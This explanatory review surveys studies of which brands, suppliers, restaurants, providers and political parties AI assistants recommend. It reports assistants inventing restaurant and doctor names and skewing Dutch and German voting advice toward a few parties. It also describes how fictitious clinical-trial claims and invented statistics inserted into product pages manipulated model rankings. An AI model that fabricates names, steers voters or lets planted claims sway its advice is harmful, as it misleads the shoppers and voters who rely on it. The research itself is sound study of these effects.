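Before 2026, researchers mostly compared global and local brands. Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024), in *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, tested models on four categories of brands. The models disproportionately associated global brands with positive attributes and disproportionately suggested luxury gifts for people in rich countries. Information about a brand's country of origin could shift some answers back towards local brands. These results concern what models associate with brands, so they are limited evidence of which brands assistants recommend to shoppers.

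Malthouse and colleagues studied the lists of brands that assistants recommend, using a method that can detect firms the assistants leave out. They identified most of each category's competitors from market data before collecting the recommendations, then added brands that had come up in trial runs. They asked about cordless drills, hiking jackets, coffee makers, cat food and cruises.

The same five brands appeared in every list for cat food, as happened with drills. Many of the missing brands were large. No model listed L.L.Bean, Eddie Bauer or REI for hiking jackets, or Braun or Philips for coffee makers. Viking featured prominently among cruise lines while Disney rarely appeared, even though surveys found that consumers think of Disney far more readily.

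Some of these omissions may reflect a preference for expensive brands. Models favoured Patagonia and Arc'teryx over L.L.Bean and Eddie Bauer, and DeWalt and Milwaukee over Craftsman and Black+Decker. The researchers found no such pattern in the other three categories. When their prompts described hikers and their needs in detail without naming any brand, L.L.Bean still appeared in only 5.4% of lists, compared with 35% for Craftsman in lists of drills.

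To find out what predicted a prominent place, Malthouse and colleagues scored each brand by how often and how high it appeared in assistants' lists. A brand gets 1 point for a list in which it comes first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and 0 if absent. Its score is the average over all lists. Across 82 brands, Google searches were the best predictor of this score, followed by the volume of online conversation about the brand. Advertising spending predicted almost nothing once the researchers accounted for the other measures.

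This is mildly good news for challengers, because a large advertising budget doesn't seem to directly get a firm recommended. But advertising may lead people to search for a brand and talk about it, and its effect would then appear in the analysis as an effect of searches and conversation.

Malthouse and colleagues describe their evidence of popularity bias as very limited, while Monaco and colleagues call the bias persistent. They disagree mostly because they define popularity differently. Malthouse and colleagues measured it with consumer surveys, and Monaco and colleagues with Google searches. When Malthouse and colleagues also used searches, they too found that the brands people search for more did better.

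### Suppliers to businesses

Employees of companies that sell AI-visibility services produced almost all the large counts of which business suppliers assistants recommend. These companies earn money when firms worry about being left out, so their most alarming figures need particular care.

*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports a result that is not alarming. Żatuchin, who is affiliated with a university in Tallinn and the vendor Rankfor.AI, chose ten brands in each of five industries: business software, consulting, financial technology, e-commerce and health technology. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity answered 250 questions five times each in February 2026 and again in September.

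In every industry, mentions were more evenly distributed than company size, measured mainly by revenue. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, and for ten brands it runs from 0, when all are equal, to 0.9, when one has everything. In business software it was 0.19 for mentions and 0.81 for size, and in consulting it was 0.23 and 0.45. Larger brands got more mentions overall, but the largest brand got the most mentions in only two industries, consulting and e-commerce. McKinsey, sixth in size among the ten consultancies, was second in mentions.

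As in the Italian study, the sample limits this result. Żatuchin picked revenue leaders and some regional challengers, so the comparison is mostly between established firms. The shares hardly changed between February and September, but both rounds used the same models, so we can't tell whether a new model would favour the same firms.

The study's counts can also change greatly depending on how the software matches firm names. In an earlier version, the software counted the accounting firm EY in 2,912 answers because it matched the letters "ey" anywhere in an answer, including inside "they" and "key". The corrected count is 437.

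Studies that include smaller suppliers find a much steeper drop. In *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) sorted 533 brands into five tiers of prominence and analysed about 37,000 answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models. They work for Unusual, an AI-visibility company. The table gives their results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search and a high level of reasoning. A brand "turns up" if its name appears in the model's search queries or results. The last column is an approximation, calculated by multiplying the other two.

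| Tier | Turns up in relevant searches | Recommended if it turns up | Recommended overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category leaders | 77% | 40% | 31% |
| Established challengers | 60% | 47% | 28% |
| Mid-market brands | 23% | 35% | 8% |
| Specialists | 8% | 25% | 2% |
| Regional firms | 3% | 13% | 0.4% |

Established challengers do almost as well as the leaders, because Claude recommends them more readily once it finds them. Small firms fall behind mainly at the search stage. The researchers drew the specialists largely from recent start-ups, and 48% of the specialists and 52% of the regional firms never appeared in any of the 37,000 runs.

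Part of the gap comes from how the researchers defined the tiers and the relevant questions. They took the top tiers from G2 and Gartner industry rankings, which assistants may well read when they search, so high-tier brands had a built-in advantage. They also counted a question as relevant to a firm if it concerned the firm's industry, even if the firm didn't serve the buyer's country. Assistants are often right to leave a British payroll provider out of a general answer. In a companion study, *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026), regional brands appeared when the buyer's description gave a location. British buyers got BrightPay, and German buyers got the accounting software lexoffice.

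The search tool also affects which firms turn up. Jack and colleagues compared the assistants' built-in search with two outside services, Exa and Brave. Of the specialists that turned up at all, 60% did so only through one of the outside services, compared with 14% of category leaders. A developer could therefore make smaller suppliers easier to find by changing the search tool, without retraining the model.

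*Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026), which uses data from another vendor, shows a similar drop. Top-tier brands appeared in 73% of answers to questions that named no brand, second-tier brands in 44% and third-tier brands in 11%. Sorting the brands into tiers was partly subjective, and the author had not yet checked whether other people would sort them the same way.

### Restaurants that no assistant names

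To find out how many firms assistants ignore, Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, compiled a full list of restaurants, cafés and bars in two tourist areas of Bali, Canggu and Ubud, and found 4,776 on Google's maps service. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity then gave 2,208 answers to 96 questions from eight kinds of customer, such as a remote worker looking for a quiet café. Norly, which sells AI-visibility tools to restaurants and hotels, funded and ran the study, but Pitenin published the analysis plan before collecting the main data.

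The assistants never recommended 85.6% of the venues, including 72.6% of those with at least 50 Google ratings. Short lists alone can't explain this, because the assistants made 9,791 recommendations, about two per venue. If they had chosen at random, they would have left out only about 13% of venues. But random choices would often not fit a specific request, such as one for a vegan restaurant, and many venues may not have suited any of the eight customers. More varied questions would also have led the assistants to recommend more venues.

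Among the venues that were recommended at all, no small group dominated. The most recommended café received 1.9% of all recommendations, and the top 25 venues together received 28.5%. Only eight venues were in the top 20 of all four assistants, so one assistant may often recommend a café that another overlooks.

Written information about a venue was a better predictor of a recommendation than its star rating. The odds of being recommended were 1.9 times as high for venues with their own website, and 1.6 times as high for each additional standard deviation in the number of reviews. The average rating made no detectable difference to whether a venue was recommended, but among recommended venues, those with higher ratings were more likely to be named first. The assistants also recommended permanently closed venues 93 times, which can happen when old web pages about a venue remain online.

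Two American studies also found that the number of reviews matters more than the rating. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) found that recommended restaurants had three to five times as many reviews as the typical restaurant, but ratings at most a tenth of a star higher. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026) analysed nearly a million requests for restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. In its model of which restaurants get recommended, the number of Yelp reviews had 14 times the weight of the rating.

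A preference for restaurants with many reviews can be reasonable, because an average of 4.6 stars from 2,000 customers is better evidence of quality than 4.9 stars from twelve. But the preference still works against newly opened restaurants, which can't have 2,000 reviews however good they are.

In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had twelve models choose among five hotels with randomly assigned features, including whether the hotel belonged to a chain. Guest rating and price mattered most, and a top rating raised a hotel's chance of selection by 31.6 percentage points. Pitenin argues that this only appears to conflict with the café findings, because the experiment gave the models all five hotels to compare, whereas an assistant has to consider a real café before its rating can matter.

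Chen and colleagues tested whether restaurants go unnamed simply because models lack information about them. When asked for ten restaurants in a neighbourhood, with no list to choose from, the average model never named 94.2% of those nearby, even after 320 requests from customers of different ages, incomes and backgrounds. About 31% of the names it gave matched no real restaurant in the area. When the researchers had the models pick ten from a list of 100 real restaurants, the invented names disappeared, but the average model still never chose 41.5% of the restaurants on the list. All five models never chose the same 18.8%, compared with the 2% expected if they had chosen independently.

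So better data would remove fictitious restaurants, but some real ones would still have no chance of being recommended. Models also tend to recommend the same restaurants, which makes it harder for a restaurant neglected by one assistant to find customers through another. The Bali results are more encouraging on this point, perhaps because those assistants all searched the web and drew on different sources.

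### Chains and independents

Chen and colleagues' simulation suggests that AI recommendations would shift business from prominent restaurant chains to independent restaurants. They assumed that 10% of restaurant visits in each neighbourhood followed the models' recommendations instead of people's current habits. The average independent restaurant gained about $14,300 a year, while the average McDonald's lost about $42,400 and the average Chick-fil-A about $35,800. Business moved from fast food towards bars, seafood and other sit-down restaurants.

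The models were not just naming the best-known brands, since McDonald's is far more famous than any independent restaurant. McDonald's is famous for being cheap and quick, but people who recommend restaurants probably write more about places known for being worth a visit.

The simulation likely overstates how much business chains would lose. Many people go to McDonald's because it is near or on their way, and they have no reason to ask an assistant first.

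Some independents lose visits even though independents gain on average. The simulation reallocates 10% of all restaurant visits in proportion to recommendations, so any restaurant that a model never recommends, chain or independent, loses 10% of its visits. An assistant can therefore favour independents as a group while concentrating visits on the ones that people already write about.

### Large cities, small cities and local services

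Assistants answering from memory favour firms in large cities, and web search removes most of that advantage. Ibrahim and Zaki asked assistants for doctors, nursing homes, hospitals and financial advisers in the 100 largest metropolitan areas of the United States and checked the names against official registers. Without web search, the names that matched real providers were mostly in the largest areas, but with web search the match rate was similar in large and small areas. The smallest area had about 600,000 people, so the study doesn't cover small towns, where there are fewer pages that a search can find.

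Many of the recommendations that models made from memory were no use to any real provider. When GPT-5.6 Terra named doctors without searching the web, only 11% matched a doctor in the right city, compared with 64% when it searched. Searching raised the match rate for nursing homes from 33% to 71%. The rate for hospitals hardly changed, from 48% to 53%, perhaps because more information about each one is online. Small providers therefore have more to gain from web search than large institutions do.

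This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that web search did not reduce the share of restaurants that assistants never named, and increased it in three of the five cities studied. Search can replace a fictitious doctor with a real one without making the list longer.

The results for financial advisers directly test whether the firms that models recommend from training data alone are also the better ones. Without web search, the recommended firms were 3.6 times as likely as registered firms in general to have disclosed misconduct, even after Ibrahim and Zaki adjusted for firm size. With web search, they were less likely than average to have disclosed any. One possible reason for the higher rate without search is that misconduct generates news coverage, which makes a firm's name more common in training text. Ibrahim and Zaki dropped any name that matched more than one entry in the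 register, which excluded some of the biggest names, such as Morgan Stanley.

No comparable audit seems to exist for plumbers, electricians and other tradespeople. They probably resemble doctors more than restaurants, since there are many of them and little online about each one. If so, an assistant that answers from memory will often invent a name, and one that searches will depend on the directories and review sites it can reach.

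## Whether a better product or page can beat a known name

Experiments that put different names on the same product page can show whether assistants favour well-known brands for their names or for their products, which audits can't. In most of these experiments a known name helps, but a rival with a visibly better price or rating often beats it. Rewording a page without adding facts has a much smaller effect.

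### The same page under different names

Monaco and colleagues followed their audit with an experiment on 24 of its questions, six from each sector. For each question, they gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Perplexity's Sonar and DeepSeek V3.2 the text of five product pages from brands' official websites and asked for a ranking, with web search off. They changed only the page that had ranked closest to the middle in a trial run, since it had room to move up or down. They replaced every name on it, including the brand, product and web address, and kept the other words the same. They collected 38,400 rankings, rotating the order of the pages so that each appeared in every position equally often.

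The page ranked 3.21 on average under its real names and 3.65 under invented ones, a loss of 0.44 places. By comparison, it lost 0.27 places when it came last in the prompt instead of first.

| Names compared on the same page | Places gained | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Its real brand and product, over an invented brand and product | 0.44 | 0.23 to 0.69 |
| Its real brand, over an invented brand | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.51 |
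| A less popular real brand, over an invented brand | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| A more popular real brand, over a less popular real brand | 0.05 | -0.11 to 0.22 |

In the last three rows, the page always carried the same invented product name, so only the brand differed. A known brand helped the page, but a better-known one gave it no measurable further advantage. For 15 of the questions, the researchers could also give the two other brands their own real products. The more popular brand then beat the invented one by 0.27 places and the less popular brand by 0.29.

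Popularity could still have a moderate effect on rank, because the interval in the last row extends to 0.22 places. Some of the less popular brands in the experiment, such as Mizuno, Neutrogena and Zurich, are also well known, while others, such as Panda Bike, are small firms. Assistants had named every one of them in the audit, so the experiment did not test firms that assistants never name.

A known name can also count against a product. Chen and Koudas gave the small models they used for ChatGPT and Gemini five product descriptions of equal length and asked for a top three, sometimes with the brand names hidden. When the names were shown, the cable company Spectrum made ChatGPT's top three 33 percentage points less often, while Google Fiber gained 12 points and Loopio, a little-known software vendor, gained 16. Many of the questions were about fibre internet, and for those the model ranked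 a cable company lower even when the facts were identical.

They then assigned the names at random and told the models that the names carried no information. The same description still reached ChatGPT's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. The average is 60%, since three of the five products make the top three. What a model has learned about a firm, good or bad, therefore affects how it ranks the firm's product, even when it is told to ignore the name.

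Models differ in which brands they favour. *PriceBench* (2026) tested 23 models on booking hotels. When price and measured quality were equal, 11 of the models preferred all five hotel chains in the test to an independent hotel. The number fell to 7 after adjusting for neighbourhood, so location explained part of the apparent preference for chains. Two models from the same developer were no more alike in their brand preferences than two from different developers. An independent hotel could therefore do well with one assistant and badly with another.

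### How much better a newcomer has to look

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, tested what happens when products differ in quality as well as name. They began with lists of ten skincare products that had the same ingredients, price, rating and number of reviews. One carried a well-known name such as CeraVe, and the other nine carried invented names. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend one product from each list. The known brand won all 670 trials, when it would have won about 10% if the models had no preference for names. Charging cables and batteries gave the same result, so the preference isn't limited to products that are hard to judge before buying.

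This result is compatible with Monaco and colleagues' 0.44 places, although the effect looks far stronger. If ten products differ only in name, even a slight preference for a known name can decide every choice. Monaco and colleagues' five pages described different products, so the models had many other reasons to rank one above another.

Known brands lost most of their advantage when a rival looked better. When Chu and Hou had models choose between a known brand and an invented one with clearly better specifications, the models chose the invented brand about 97% of the time. With equal specifications, the invented brand won about 6% of the time, but a rating just 0.1 stars higher raised that to 64%. They estimated by interpolation that it would win half the time with a lead of 0.075 stars, a price 7.3% lower or 1.6 times as many reviews.

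These thresholds are averages over models that behaved very differently. With a lead of 0.1 stars, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. With Claude, a better rating alone did not make up for an unknown name, as the invented brand never won more than 42.5% of the time at any rating lead in the test.

Chu and Hou describe the brand as a tie-breaker that matters most when a model has no other basis for choosing. They calculate that product specifications explained 82.4% of the variation in rankings and brand only 1.2%. These percentages depend on how much the experimenters vary each factor, and Chu and Hou varied quality a lot. Among products of medium quality, the known brand had an average rank of 1.5 out of ten, compared with 5.6 for the unknown brands.

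Tie-breakers matter a lot in markets where most products look alike, such as insurance and face cream. A newcomer in these markets has to be visibly better than an established firm, which only has to match its rivals.

A real newcomer also seldom starts out equal to its rivals in everything but name. In the skincare experiment, every product had 5,000 reviews unless the researchers were testing the effect of review numbers. A firm in its first year may have 25, which puts it behind even without the effect of its name. Its rating would also depend heavily on luck. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one star, the average of 25 reviews has a standard error of 0.2 stars (1 divided by the square root of 25), twice the lead that moved the invented brand from 6% to 64%.

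In these experiments, a better number on the page beats a known name, but that number may be a poor measure of the product. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points in 14 of 17 models, even though customer ratings often correlate poorly with objective measures of quality. A newcomer with a more effective cream is still tied with the known brand if customers don't rate the cream higher.

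Other evidence suggests that familiarity can do more than break ties. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models that searched for items and chose one for a user, and found that the models preferred items from certain sources, meaning the websites or services offering them. An item that met one requirement fewer still won about two-thirds of the time when it came from a preferred source and the better item came from a disfavoured one. When the sources were swapped, the worse item almost never won.

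Song and colleagues also found that supplying missing information about the items reduced the preference, which fits the view that models rely on a name when they lack facts. But a source isn't the same as a brand, so a newcomer might overcome part of the problem by selling through a website that models already favour.

### Invented brands and real newcomers

Monaco et al. and Chu and Hou both used invented brands to stand in for new firms. Unlike an invented brand, a real new firm has a working website and perhaps a few reviews or a mention in the local press. A model might rank an invented name low because the name looks fake, which would be weak evidence of how it treats a real start-up.

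Chu and Hou give two reasons for rejecting the explanation that models refuse to trust unknown names. First, if models did refuse, a rating lead of 0.1 stars would not be enough to change their recommendations. Second, the size of the handicap depends on the known brand. With that lead, an invented brand beat Duracell batteries 67% of the time but Anker charging cables only 43%. These results rule out a flat refusal to recommend unknown names, but not mild distrust, which a small rating lead could also overcome.

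In a ranking, a bonus for known names looks the same as a penalty for unknown ones, but the difference affects how a newcomer can catch up. If models favour more famous names, catching up might take many years. If they rank only unrecognised names lower, a modest amount of independent coverage might be enough. Monaco and colleagues' results favour the second explanation, because brands with relatively few Google searches did about as well as famous ones. But this is an inference from established brands, and newcomers may fare differently.

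Both main experiments also ran without live search, so the models couldn't look up unfamiliar firms. Chen and Koudas's data suggest that search would help such firms gain a steady position. Without search, a single ranking of the small software vendors correctly predicted which of two vendors ChatGPT's model would place higher only 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With search, the figure was about 80%. Search made almost no difference for the large internet providers, because the model already ranked them fairly consistently from memory.

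Search can also remove a famous firm from consideration. Chu and Hou built a simple search tool that compared product descriptions with the user's request and passed only the five closest matches to the model. The known brand's description matched the request less well than most of the others. When nobody had optimized their descriptions, the brand never reached the model and so was never recommended. When the tool passed on all ten descriptions, the known brand won every time. Commercial search systems use many other signals, so this test mainly shows that a famous name doesn't help if the search step ignores it.

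### What rewriting a page can do

OpenAI began testing labelled ads below ChatGPT's answers in February 2026 and, according to Chu and Hou, says the ads don't affect the answers. A firm that wants to appear in the answer has to improve its own web pages or influence what others write about it. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is rewriting web pages so that AI assistants mention or cite them more.

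Chu and Hou found that persuasive text could let an invented brand beat a known one with identical specifications. When they added claims of authority to the invented brand's description, such as a partnership with dermatologists and a peer-reviewed clinical trial on 120 people, it won 73% of head-to-head choices, up from about 4%. A real rating lead of 0.17 stars or a price cut of about 15% would have had the same effect. Enthusiastic testimonials raised its share to 51%, but warnings about limited stock raised it to only 12%.

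The clinical trials were fictitious, so a dishonest newcomer could gain as much as one with real evidence, at least with a model that doesn't check. Stronger claims did not always work better. The boldest version raised GPT-4o-mini's rate to 92.5% but cut Claude's from 55% to 9%.

Rewriting a page helps it far less when the rewrite adds no claims. Monaco and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rewrite each target page in three ways: with a clearer structure, in more fluent prose and in an authoritative tone. They kept a rewrite only if another model found no fact added or removed and the length stayed within 15% of the original. The rewrites gained 0.02 places on average, and the 95% interval excludes a gain of more than 0.05.

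The same contrast appears in *GEO*, the paper that named the practice. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) reported that rewriting could raise a website's visibility by up to 40%. They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for a question and measured how much of its answer drew on each page, with more weight for text near the beginning. They argued that GEO could help small businesses compete, because the lowest-ranked pages gained the most. The table shows the change in visibility when they applied the same method to all five pages at once.

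| Method | Page ranked first by Google | Page ranked fifth by Google |
|---|---|---|
| Adding citations to sources | -30.3% | +115.1% |
| Adding quotations | -22.9% | +99.7% |
| Adding statistics | -20.6% | +97.9% |
| More authoritative tone | -6.0% | +6.1% |
| More fluent prose | -2.0% | +2.2% |

The large gains all came from adding material, while changes of style moved the fifth-ranked page's share of the answer by only 2% to 6%. This agrees with the null result for fact-preserving rewrites. The percentages are also relative, so a page with a small share of the answer could double it and still have a small share. A low position on Google doesn't mean a name is unknown, since a famous firm's page can rank fifth.

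Later tests mostly found smaller effects. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested nine rewriting methods on six kinds of content, from retail products to news. With GPT-4o-mini, only 3 of the 54 combinations produced a statistically significant improvement, and with Claude 3.5 Haiku none did. The best method moved a retail product up 0.36 places on average, whereas putting its page first in the model's input moved it up 2.77.

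Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement to what each team measured. Aggarwal and colleagues counted the words an answer devoted to a page, while Puerto's team recorded how early the answer cited it. An assistant can write more about a product without recommending it more highly. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of the field, rejects the 40% figure as a general claim because it is the best result on one measure in one setup.

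But rewriting can have a large effect when nothing else separates the products. For *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) published pages for 80 fictional brands. Each brand had six versions of the same product, one with the original text and five rewritten by different GEO methods, and their prices differed by a fraction of a percent. If the text made no difference, each version would come first about 17% of the time. The version rewritten by a method called CORE came first 76% of the time on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini.

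CORE repeatedly revises a text based on how models rank it, and the researchers also gave it feedback from ChatGPT. Monaco and colleagues' rewrites had no such feedback and had to compete with pages about different products. All the competing pages in the CORE test were equally unknown, so the result doesn't show that tuned text can beat a famous name. The CORE researchers also gave the assistants the pages' addresses, so the assistants didn't have to find them.

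CORE's success was also fragile. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which read the same texts without web access, ranked CORE's versions last on average and most often put the originals first. When prices were equal, Gemini put CORE's version first 82.5% of the time with the pages in random order, but only 24% and 29% of the time in two fixed orders.

Kong and colleagues also checked the rewritten descriptions for numbers that the product specifications didn't support. They flagged one of CORE's 80 descriptions and all 80 from the method that adds statistics, whose instructions allow hypothetical data. Adding statistics was one of the most successful methods in the original GEO study, so some of GEO's apparent benefit may come from invented numbers.

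For real pages, being found by an assistant's search seems to matter more than most of what GEO consultants advise. Chen and Koudas found that pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18% more citations, but the advantage disappeared when they compared pages on the same website. Popular websites use these blocks more, and assistants cite popular websites more anyway. Differences in how ChatGPT's own search retrieved pages explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same site, while the pages' features explained 2.8%.

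Pages whose titles closely matched people's questions tended to get more citations. A one-standard-deviation closer match was associated with 26% more citations in the market with many small vendors and 14% more in the home-internet market. A small firm may therefore gain more from writing a page that directly answers a customer's question than from polishing its prose.

### When every challenger optimizes

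Even a method that works may stop working once competitors copy it. In Chu and Hou's last experiment, the known skincare brand kept a neutral description while 0, 1, 3, 6 or all 9 of the invented brands added the same kind of clinical claim. The models again recommended one product out of ten. The benefit to each brand that added a claim is its average share of the recommendations.

| Invented brands making claims | Known brand's share | Combined share of brands making claims | Share for each |
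|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | none | none |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% | 0.802 |
| 3 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 0.150 |
| 6 | 75.4% | 24.6% | 0.041 |
| 9 | 93.8% | 6.2% | 0.007 |

When only one invented brand made the claim, it took most of the known brand's recommendations. When all nine made it, the claim no longer distinguished any of them, and the models mostly went back to recommending the known brand. The researchers compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. Each invented brand gains by making the claim whatever the others do, but the nine together do best when only one makes it.

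Puerto and colleagues also found that the gains from rewriting shrank as more pages adopted a method. This is partly because one page can rise in a ranking only if another falls. Aggarwal and colleagues found that lower-ranked pages gained even when all five pages adopted the same method, but they didn't test whether a famous name would win once every page had improved.

Invented brands that abstained while others made claims received no recommendations in 1,414 trials. Chu and Hou conclude that brands may have to "optimize or become invisible". However, the known brand had also won every time before any brand optimized, so the invented brands lost no recommendations by abstaining, though they did miss the chance to be the only brand with a claim.

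The known brand didn't advertise clinical trials either, and it recovered to 93.8% with its text unchanged. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if it did advertise them. A large skincare company is more likely than a start-up to have real trials to cite, so in practice even the first challenger to make such a claim might gain less than the table suggests.

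## Which parties assistants recommend to voters

Parties publish their positions, so voting advice is easier to check than restaurant recommendations. Researchers can give an assistant a voter's views, ask which party to choose, and compare the reply with the result from a voting advice application or a formula. Such tests in the Netherlands, Germany and Denmark all found skewed advice, as did a simpler test in Spain. The favoured parties have little in common. They include Spain's governing Socialists, Germany's far-right opposition and a small party on the Danish far left. Assistants also passed over several large or governing parties, which is hard to explain by prominence alone.

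### Matching a voter to a party

Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, run by the Federal Agency for Civic Education, calculates how closely a voter's answers match each party's. The voter and the parties answer "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" to the same 38 statements, such as one proposing to abolish family reunification for recognised refugees. According to *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024), a party gets one point when its answer is the same as the voter's, half a point when only one of the two is neutral, and none when the answers are opposite. The match is the party's percentage of the maximum score.

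Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, used a formula that also counts how far apart the voter and the party are, and how much the voter cares:

match with party j = −Σᵢ wᵢ × |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢⱼ is the party's position, and wᵢ is the importance the voter gives the issue. Perfect agreement scores 0, and every disagreement lowers the score.

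The table compares an invented voter with two invented parties. Positions run from 1 to 11 and importance from 1 to 5, as in the German data. Higher positions mean lower taxes, stricter immigration rules and putting economic growth before the climate.

| Issue | Importance | Voter | Moderate party | Importance × distance | Hard-line party | Importance × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and services | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 9 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
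| Immigration | 5 | 9 | 8 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 11 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Climate and growth | 2 | 7 | 7 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 11 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Total | | | | 14 | | 30 |

The moderate party scores −14 and the hard-line party −30, so the formula recommends the moderate party.

Directional voting, another reasonable rule, gives the opposite advice. Under this rule, which Atkinson and Saproza mention as something an assistant might be doing, people favour the party that pushes hardest in their direction. In its simplest form, the rule subtracts the midpoint of the scale, here 6, from the voter's and the party's positions on each issue, multiplies the two results together and by the issue's importance, and adds up the products. The moderate party scores −6 + 30 + 2 = 26 and the hard-line party −9 + 75 + 10 = 76. An assistant whose advice differs from the distance formula's may therefore be following a different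 rule, not making a mistake. Voting advice applications also have to choose a rule, but they usually publish it.

### The Dutch vacuum cleaner

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested four chatbots before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025. It used statements from two voting advice applications, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, to build voter profiles that matched the positions of different parties. According to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025), the authority asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's chatbot to name the three best parties for each of 1,500 profiles.

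In more than 56% of cases, the party that came first was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's anti-immigration party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of Greens and Labour, according to the authority's *AP warns* (2025). With one chatbot, the two parties' combined share was above 80%. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV at 30% and GroenLinks-PvdA at 25%. Four parties almost never came first, even when a profile exactly matched one of them: the Christian Democrats (CDA), the farmers' party BBB, the orthodox Protestant SGP and DENK, a party with roots among Dutch people of Turkish and Moroccan descent.

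The authority's own report, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), calls this a "vacuum cleaner effect". The chatbots got the voter's side of politics roughly right, but they recommended GroenLinks-PvdA to most left-wing progressive profiles and the PVV to most right-wing conservative ones. They almost never recommended parties in the political centre.

This could happen even if the chatbots had only a slight tendency to connect right-wing views with the PVV. Suppose a model gives a profile a 40% chance of fitting the PVV best and a 30% chance of fitting the liberal-conservative VVD best. If it always names the most likely party, as GPT-4o did with abstract options in Jang and colleagues' test, it will recommend the PVV to every voter with that profile. The authority did not test whether this caused its results, but they follow the same pattern.

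The apparent size of the skew depends on the baseline. Polls gave the two parties just over a third of the vote, according to torre.news' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning* (2025), and they won 46 of the 150 seats, or 31%. The chatbots recommended them 1.8 times as often as their share of seats would suggest. But the voter profiles were built around party positions, not drawn from the electorate. If the profiles were spread evenly over the 15 parties in parliament, the two parties should have come first in about 13% of cases, which puts the ratio above 4. The missing recommendations for the CDA, BBB, SGP and DENK can be judged without a baseline, since a chatbot should recommend a party to a voter who agrees with it on everything.

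The chatbots' advice also had little to do with how well the parties did. D66, a centrist liberal party that the chatbots recommended far less often than the two favourites, won the most votes. The CDA won 18 seats, up from 5. We can't tell from this whether the advice changed any votes, because few people had asked for it. The University of Amsterdam's *Don’t ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports a survey in which 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to use AI for such advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and older.

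The PVV had won the most seats in 2023 and was leading the polls, so prominence may have helped it. Being in office did not help any party, as the PVV had left the governing coalition months earlier and GroenLinks-PvdA was in opposition. Of the two parties still in the caretaker government, the VVD seldom came first and BBB almost never did.

### Six thousand German voters

Atkinson and Saproza used real voters instead of fictitious ones. After the federal election of February 2025, the German Longitudinal Election Study had asked people for their positions on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate change, and how important each issue was to them. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the answers of 6,022 people who had voted, without personal details such as age and education, and asked which party each should choose. For comparison, they calculated the best party for each voter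 with the distance formula and party positions from the 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place parties on numerical scales.

Gemini agreed with the formula for just under 70% of voters. The main difference was the far-right AfD. Gemini recommended it to 29% of voters and the formula to 19% or 20%, while 15% said they had voted for it. Die Linke, a left-wing party, got about 2% of Gemini's recommendations and 5% of the formula's. Gemini hardly ever recommended the BSW, a party that broke away from Die Linke and combines left-wing economics with strict views on immigration. Gemini recommended the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), Social Democrats (SPD) and Greens about as often as the formula did.

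As in the Netherlands, when the assistants disagreed with the formula, they mostly recommended another party on the same side of politics. The extra AfD recommendations went mainly to people whom the formula matched with the CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. On the left, the assistants recommended the SPD to most of the voters whom the formula matched with Die Linke. They recommended the AfD to many of those it matched with the BSW.

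If Gemini simply favoured the biggest party on each side, that would explain the SPD's gains on the left, but the CDU/CSU, which won that election and supplied the new chancellor, should have gained on the right. The directional rule could explain why voters on the right moved from the CDU/CSU to the AfD, as in the worked example, but on the left it should also have moved some keen supporters of higher social spending from the SPD to Die Linke.

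The advice was still useful by the researchers' measure. If the voters had followed it, slightly more than half would have moved to a party closer to them on the three issues. Just over a third would have kept the party they had chosen, and about 12% would have moved to a worse match. The average gain was equivalent to switching to a party about 1.5 points closer to the voter on an issue of the highest importance. After allowing for other differences between voters, the predicted gain was 43% higher for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% higher for those with the least education than for those with the most.

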